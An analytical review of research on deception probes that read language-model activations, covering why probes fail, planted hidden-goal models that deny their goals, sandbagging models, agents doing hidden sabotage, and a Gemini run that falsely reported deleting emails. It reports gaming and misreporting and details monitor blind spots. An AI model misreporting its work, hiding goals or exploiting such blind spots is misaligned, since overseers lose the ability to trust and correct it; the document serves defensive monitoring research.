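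This suits the benchmark's labels, which describe behaviour and not intent. The judge marks a report as falsification if the record of the agent's actions contradicts an explicit claim in the report. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The report counts as falsification whether Gemini knew the claim was untrue or had lost track of what it had done.

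A developer can use such a probe to check the reports of a model whose activations are unavailable. But the probe may also have learned to predict the judge's opinion, as the human simulator does, except that the judge here is an AI. The test provides little evidence about the benchmark's two other kinds of deception, concealing a known problem and describing it evasively, because 37 of the 39 deceptive transcripts contained falsification.

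When the transcripts are identical, better labels couldn't make the GLM probe read Gemini's hidden state, because GLM receives only the transcript. A probe on Gemini's own activations would avoid this limit, but if it were trained on the same labels, it could learn either whether the record contradicts the report or whether Gemini believes its report is false. These two variables have the same value whenever Gemini has understood the record. To separate them, the developer would need runs in which Gemini misread the record and sincerely reported something false, and would need to label those runs as honest.

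## How to tell why a probe has failed

Every monitor treats some different inputs as the same. Mahran groups together inputs that an observer can't tell apart, and shows that the observer's conclusions about an input depend only on its group. Two inputs that get different scores from a probe must therefore have different activations, but a probe can also give different activations the same score.

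A linear probe gives the same score to many different activation vectors, because its score changes only when the activations move along one direction. For a probe on one layer of Gemma 3 27B, any difference confined to the other 5,375 dimensions leaves the score unchanged.

The same asymmetry applies when a developer compares two groups of runs whose scores overlap, so a score at chance doesn't reveal the ceiling. Mahran also proves that an extra monitor increases what a set of monitors can distinguish only if it separates a pair that all the others merge. After a failure, a developer should therefore change something that could make a difference, such as the training examples, the kind of probe, the activations it reads or the situation the model is in. These tests rule out different causes:

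| Test | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same kind of probe on labelled target cases | Absence, infeasibility and the probe class | Whether the new probe reads the intended variable |
| Train a more flexible probe on the same activations | Absence and infeasibility | Whether the model computed the variable or the probe did |
| Read more layers or tokens | Absence from the run as a whole | Whether the original activations also contained it |
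| Add training examples | That the earlier score was this kind of probe's limit | How much further the score can rise |
| Plant a known variable and look for it | A procedure that misses every variable | Whether other variables are equally readable |
| Change the activations while the model runs | That the model makes no use of what the probe reads | Whether the change also disturbed something else |
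| Change the context to make the variable active | That this kind of probe can never read the variable | Whether the new context gave the answer away |

A negative result rules out much less in every row. The first four tests also can't show that a probe, however good, reads the intended variable rather than an aliased one, because the two have the same labels.

### Probes trained on the target cases

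*Beyond Liars' Bench* includes the scores needed for the first test. It used four sets of lies by Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, and two of its probes make a fair comparison. Both are logistic probes that read the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. One learned from general examples of deception. The other, the "Upper-Bound Probe", learned from half of the target set, and the paper tested it on the other half. These are their AUROCs about two-thirds of the way up the network:

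| What the model lied about | Trained on general examples | Trained on the target set |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| The answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The average rose from 0.35 to 0.94 with the same view and the same class of probe, so absence, infeasibility and the limits of linear probes can't explain most of the first probe's failures.

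A probe trained on the target set can also learn its quirks. In the last row, every lie is a denial of knowledge, so a probe could do well just by detecting denials. A classifier trained on the text alone would show how much of the 0.95 comes from wording, but the paper doesn't include one.

The results for Gemma 2 27B are less clear. The probe trained on the target set scored only 0.61 on the hazardous multiple-choice questions, which doesn't rule out any explanation, including a shortage of examples.

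*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller but substantial gap using ten deception datasets and Gemma 2 9B. It began with the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which gives the model factual statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive and trains a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received. These probes averaged an AUROC of 0.689. Linear probes trained on part of each target dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

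They then tried to close the gap by rewriting the instructions, without training the probes on target examples. The best single pair of instructions, chosen on a few held-out examples, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 pairs separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, which is 0.108 above the original recipe. Each of the 16 pairs described a different type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or a white lie.

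However, they made this choice after seeing how all 16 probes scored on the dataset in question. A developer facing an unknown kind of deception couldn't do that, and the best of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high. Natarajan and colleagues ran two checks:

- They chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.
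- They generated new examples of each type of deception. The matching probe beat the original recipe for 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three for only 8.

They conclude that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could probably achieve the full gain. The second check is weak evidence for this, because the new examples also came from instructing the model to deceive. Even when matched with hindsight, the probes scored far below those trained on the target data.

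Across 2,000 probes on the same model, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7% and the choice of factual statements 2.5%. In one example, the original probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson. A probe trained on instructions to tell an overt lie did not flag it. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

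### Testing rival explanations

A developer can test directly for an unintended variable if someone has thought of it. Kumar tested four explanations of what deception probes read in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters:

- a single direction shared by all kinds of deception
- a subspace made up of several directions
- a cone, in which a direction indicates deception but its opposite does not
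- entropy, meaning the model's uncertainty about the next token

The evidence against entropy is the clearest. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, its correlation with the probe's score never exceeded 0.454. Removing the part of the score that entropy explained lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

Kumar also rejects the single direction, partly because probes trained on one dataset did badly on others. Kumar's second argument is less convincing. It relies on probes limited to the direction in which the activations vary most, which scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes given the five directions of greatest variation scored 0.91 to 0.99. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The limited probes scored lower because the direction of greatest variation was not the one that best separated the two conditions.

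Kumar's test for a subspace was very unlikely to detect one, even if it existed. Kumar took the difference between the deceptive and honest activations for each question, then compared the spread of these differences with that of copies whose signs were flipped at random. Flipping a vector's sign doesn't change how far it extends along any direction, so the copies have essentially the same spread as the originals. Kumar found no significant subspace. The tests for a cone required one, so Kumar left that question open.

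Training on varied styles tested another explanation, that the original examples were too narrow. The results for individual styles in the 27-billion-parameter model show how much the layer mattered:

| Style absent from training | Plain probe, original layer | Plain probe, new layer | Probe trained on other styles, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
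| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |

Varied training clearly helped with sarcastic and Shakespearean answers, but at the new layer the plain probe worked well on childlike ones without it. Kumar's claim that the larger model's poor results are entirely an artefact of the training data therefore goes beyond this evidence. The plain probe for the 4-billion-parameter model also improved between the two experiments, from an average of 0.78 to 0.92 on these four styles, and Kumar doesn't explain why.

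Changing the layer did not help probes transfer between datasets. In the 27-billion-parameter model, retraining them at the best layer for the target dataset lowered the average AUROC from 0.602 to 0.574, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to have caused the transfer failures. (The 0.602 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's main transfer results, which average 0.418.) Kumar leans towards thinking that even the probes trained on varied styles detect instructions to lie, and says a decisive test would need deception without such instructions.

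### Stronger probes and more data

A more flexible probe may not help if its training examples are unsuitable. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, logistic probes trained on general examples averaged 0.46 on Mistral's four sets of lies at the deeper layer, and a probe that also used products of pairs of activations averaged 0.39. On Gemma 2 27B, the paper also tested a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features with only a few active at once. Rewriting the activations can make information easier to read but can't add any. Logistic probes averaged 0.50 on the original activations and 0.48 on the rewritten ones.

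*Telling FIBS*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested stronger probes trained on much broader data. Its dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes is false. In most of these, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation. For example, an assistant may give a wrong answer and then reply "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Anyone can label such a case from the text, without knowing which model will later read it. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

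They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. Two, one linear and one a small neural network, read a single token and average their results over the layers. A third summarises how activations vary together across the tokens of the last exchange. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that compares activations across tokens and layers. For a model whose activation vectors contain 4,096 numbers, the linear probe has about 25,000 parameters and the axial probe about 7.3 million.

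The larger probes helped more on some models than on others. On most of the larger models, all four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of one another when detecting sabotage by AI agents. On Kimi K3, the two kinds that read many tokens scored 0.98, while the linear probe scored 0.89. Kimi K3's activations across several tokens therefore allowed better detection than the linear probe achieved.

*Telling FIBS* also reports a learning curve for probes on three large models, trained on between 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts with the same mix of families. Scores on agent sabotage were still rising at the largest size, so a developer who had stopped at 3,000 would have underestimated what the probes could do. *Beyond Liars' Bench* found less benefit from variety. Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best score, though the mixture covered only those three types of lie and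 came from only 1,000 examples.

A comparison with Cooney's earlier probes helps separate the effects of some of these changes. On seven models with hidden goals, the best earlier probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94. Linear probes trained on FIBS that read only one layer at one token reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Replacing the best of these linear probes with the axial probe accounts for about half of the improvement. The axial probe is more flexible and also reads more of the model's activations, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. The rest of the improvement could come from the training data, the questions or the way the researchers chose honest answers.

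### Why larger models may be easier to read

Probes tend to work better on larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They trained linear probes on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes performed at about chance on 1.5-billion-parameter models and reached 70 to 80% accuracy on most larger ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning, accuracy exceeded 90%.

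The small models may have been unable to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If so, their activations contained no deception for a probe to find, and the labels described the questions rather than the model. One could test this by first asking each model the questions and keeping only those it reliably answered correctly.

Small models were also worse at following instructions. A judge classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's supposedly deceptive responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. The researchers filtered out unsuitable arguments, but even without filtering, the models' failure to follow instructions couldn't explain a score at chance. If a third of the supposedly deceptive arguments were honest, a perfect detector of real deception would still have a balanced accuracy of about 83%.

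Boxo and colleagues suggest that vector length matters because larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a linear probe more numbers to work with. But a probe can still score highly on short vectors. Kumar's probe scored 0.999 on a 1-billion-parameter model with vectors of 1,152 numbers, though it may have been reading the instruction to lie. Larger models' false arguments might also have a more recognisable style. Training a classifier on the text of each model's arguments could test this.

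### Changing the activations

Boxo and colleagues also checked whether their probes depended on one direction. They removed the direction a probe had found from the recorded activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Accuracy fell to chance only after about 20 rounds for one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two larger ones, so removing any one probe's direction did not remove the signal.

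Boxo and colleagues conclude that the larger models encode deception along many directions, but the number of rounds may partly reflect the method. The erasure method LEACE can hide a yes-or-no variable from every linear predictor by removing a single well-chosen direction. The study also changed only the recorded activations, so it didn't test whether the models used any of these directions.

Testing that requires changing the activations while the model is running and seeing whether its answers change as predicted. Jayabahu's intervention in the secret-bit game did this and made almost none of the model's answers truthful, although a different change to the activations might have had more effect.

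Adding noise to the weights is a cruder intervention that needs no probe. Mahran reviews experiments by Tice and colleagues on models instructed to underperform in tests. The right amount of noise raised these models' scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas models already doing their best got worse. Mahran suggests that noise stops the instruction from causing bad answers before it damages the underlying ability. If so, the noisy model should give the same answer to each question with or without the instruction, but Tice and colleagues did not check this. Adding noise can reveal an ability that a model was hiding, but it doesn't show where in the activations the intention to hide it was.

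### A planted goal and a changed context

*Telling FIBS* used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from Cooney's work. The researchers trained the eighth to recommend renting processors from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. For free users, it behaves like the original model.

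This version works as a positive control because the researchers know what they planted and when it should be active. With enterprise customers, the axial probe separated false denials of the goal from true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997, and it caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When one line of the system prompt described the customer as free, the AUROC fell to 0.745 and the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that, in a sense, the model doesn't believe it has the goal in that context. The weights are the same in both cases, so the result supports distinguishing a disposition from a variable that is active in the current run.

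The positive control also allows a comparison that a text monitor could not make, because two of the models gave the same denial of the same goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe might have detected the difference between the models' weights instead of the lie, but this is less likely because it learned from unrelated falsehoods in FIBS, not from the two models' denials.

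Results for the other goals were less consistent. The researchers also repeated the test with an example of the relevant behaviour in the previous turn. For the version that deliberately does badly at mathematics, the example was a maths question and the model's wrong answer. The table shows the axial probe's results:

| Hidden goal or behaviour | AUROC | False denials caught at a 2% false-positive rate | AUROC with an example in context |
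|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 1.000 |
| Promoting animal welfare | 0.935 | 50% | 0.977 |
| Optimism in certain contexts | 0.913 | 42% | 0.987 |
| Inventing citations | 0.913 | 37% | 0.988 |
| Promoting itself | 0.904 | 17% | 0.959 |
| Hiding that the user is male | 0.830 | 25% | 0.876 |
| Hiding that the user is female | 0.806 | 48% | 0.927 |
| Doing badly at mathematics | 0.626 | 5% | 0.927 |

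The researchers explain the last row by saying that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal until the example made the goal active. For independent evidence, they used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The oracle also did worst on this version, with an AUROC of 0.80, and caught only 6% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. All four kinds of probe did badly too, scoring between 0.60 and 0.64.

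But the oracle's AUROC of 0.80 also shows that the activations contained more evidence of the lie than the probe found. The AUROC bound implies that the best possible monitor of what the oracle read would have a balanced accuracy of at least 68%, ignoring sampling error. When the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully, its own probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.72. The oracle read all 64 layers and every token, whereas the axial probe read six layers of the final exchange, so some of the evidence may have been in layers or tokens that the probe didn't read. It may also have been in a form that the probe hadn't learned to detect.

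The researchers kept only the false denials where the model's chain of thought revealed the goal, so the goal was evidently active when the model wrote them. But they removed the chain of thought before computing the activations for the probe, and the goal may have become less active when the model processed the shortened transcript. This can't be the whole explanation for the probe's low score, because the axial probe still scored only 0.70 on this version in the comparison with Cooney's probes, where the chain of thought stayed in place. That comparison used different honest answers and no follow-up question, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

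This version tends to reason that it is "trained to" underperform, while other versions reason more directly about what they do or know. The researchers also mention that a probe for statements that contradict a model's beliefs might miss a lie about the model's own training.

The example in context may have helped the probe for a simpler reason. If the model has just answered a maths question wrongly, its denial that it does badly at mathematics contradicts evidence in the transcript. FIBS trained the probes to detect that kind of falsehood, so the probe could have caught the denial even if the hidden goal was no more active than before. This explanation fits the improvement for all eight versions as well as the researchers' own does.

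A useful control would be to give the same transcripts to the original Qwen model, which has no hidden goal. If a probe on its activations could still separate the two kinds of denial, the evidence would be in the text. Without that control, the rise from 0.63 to 0.93 shows only that the probe can detect this false denial in some settings. In the earlier failure, the signal seems more likely to have been weak or unfamiliar than absent, mainly because the oracle did better on the same denials.

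### High scores and few false alarms

The table of hidden goals also shows that AUROC can be a poor predictor of how well a probe works as an alarm. For self-promotion, the probe had an AUROC of 0.904 and caught 17% of false denials. For hiding that the user is female, its AUROC was lower, at 0.806, but it caught 48% of false denials at the same false-positive rate. A developer who compared AUROCs to decide where to rely on the probe would choose wrongly.

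FAR.AI nevertheless makes a strong case for reading activations. Its researchers tested probes on AI agents that carried out an ordinary computing task and, in some runs, a hidden second task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". In one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3 did.

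The probes also cost far less to run than the text monitors and don't need access to the chain of thought. FAR.AI recommends them for any deployment of a potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking skills. The experiment supports using probes as one layer of monitoring, but several features may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. The agents had instructions to carry out the hidden task. Their activations depended on their system prompts, which the text monitors could not see, so a probe might have benefited from detecting the instruction. Detecting it would not have been enough for a near-perfect score, because the researchers counted steps before the sabotage began as negatives. They also set the thresholds using the test data. On BashArena, a second set with longer episodes, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to limit false alarms.

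Thresholds set on other data were less reliable. In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and an AI judge labelled the answers as truthful or deceptive. All four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers then applied thresholds that gave a 5% false-positive rate on FIBS. On Kimi K3, none of the probes flagged a truthful answer. The axial probe caught every deceptive answer, but the linear probe caught only 17%, even though it ranked the answers well. In a separate test, where a hint led models to change their answers, the axial probe's threshold produced false-positive rates of 20% or more on the two smallest models.

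Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged their probe insufficient as a robust defence despite its high scores, and later results support their caution. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, AUROC ranged from 0.984 on one dataset to 0.374 on another, with 0.518 on sandbagging. FAR.AI responded to this problem by using broader training data, and its probes did transfer from simple falsehoods in conversation to sabotage by agents.

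They have not solved the detection of hidden goals, though. At a 2% false-positive rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of false denials across the eight versions. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and reading its output probabilities caught 39%.
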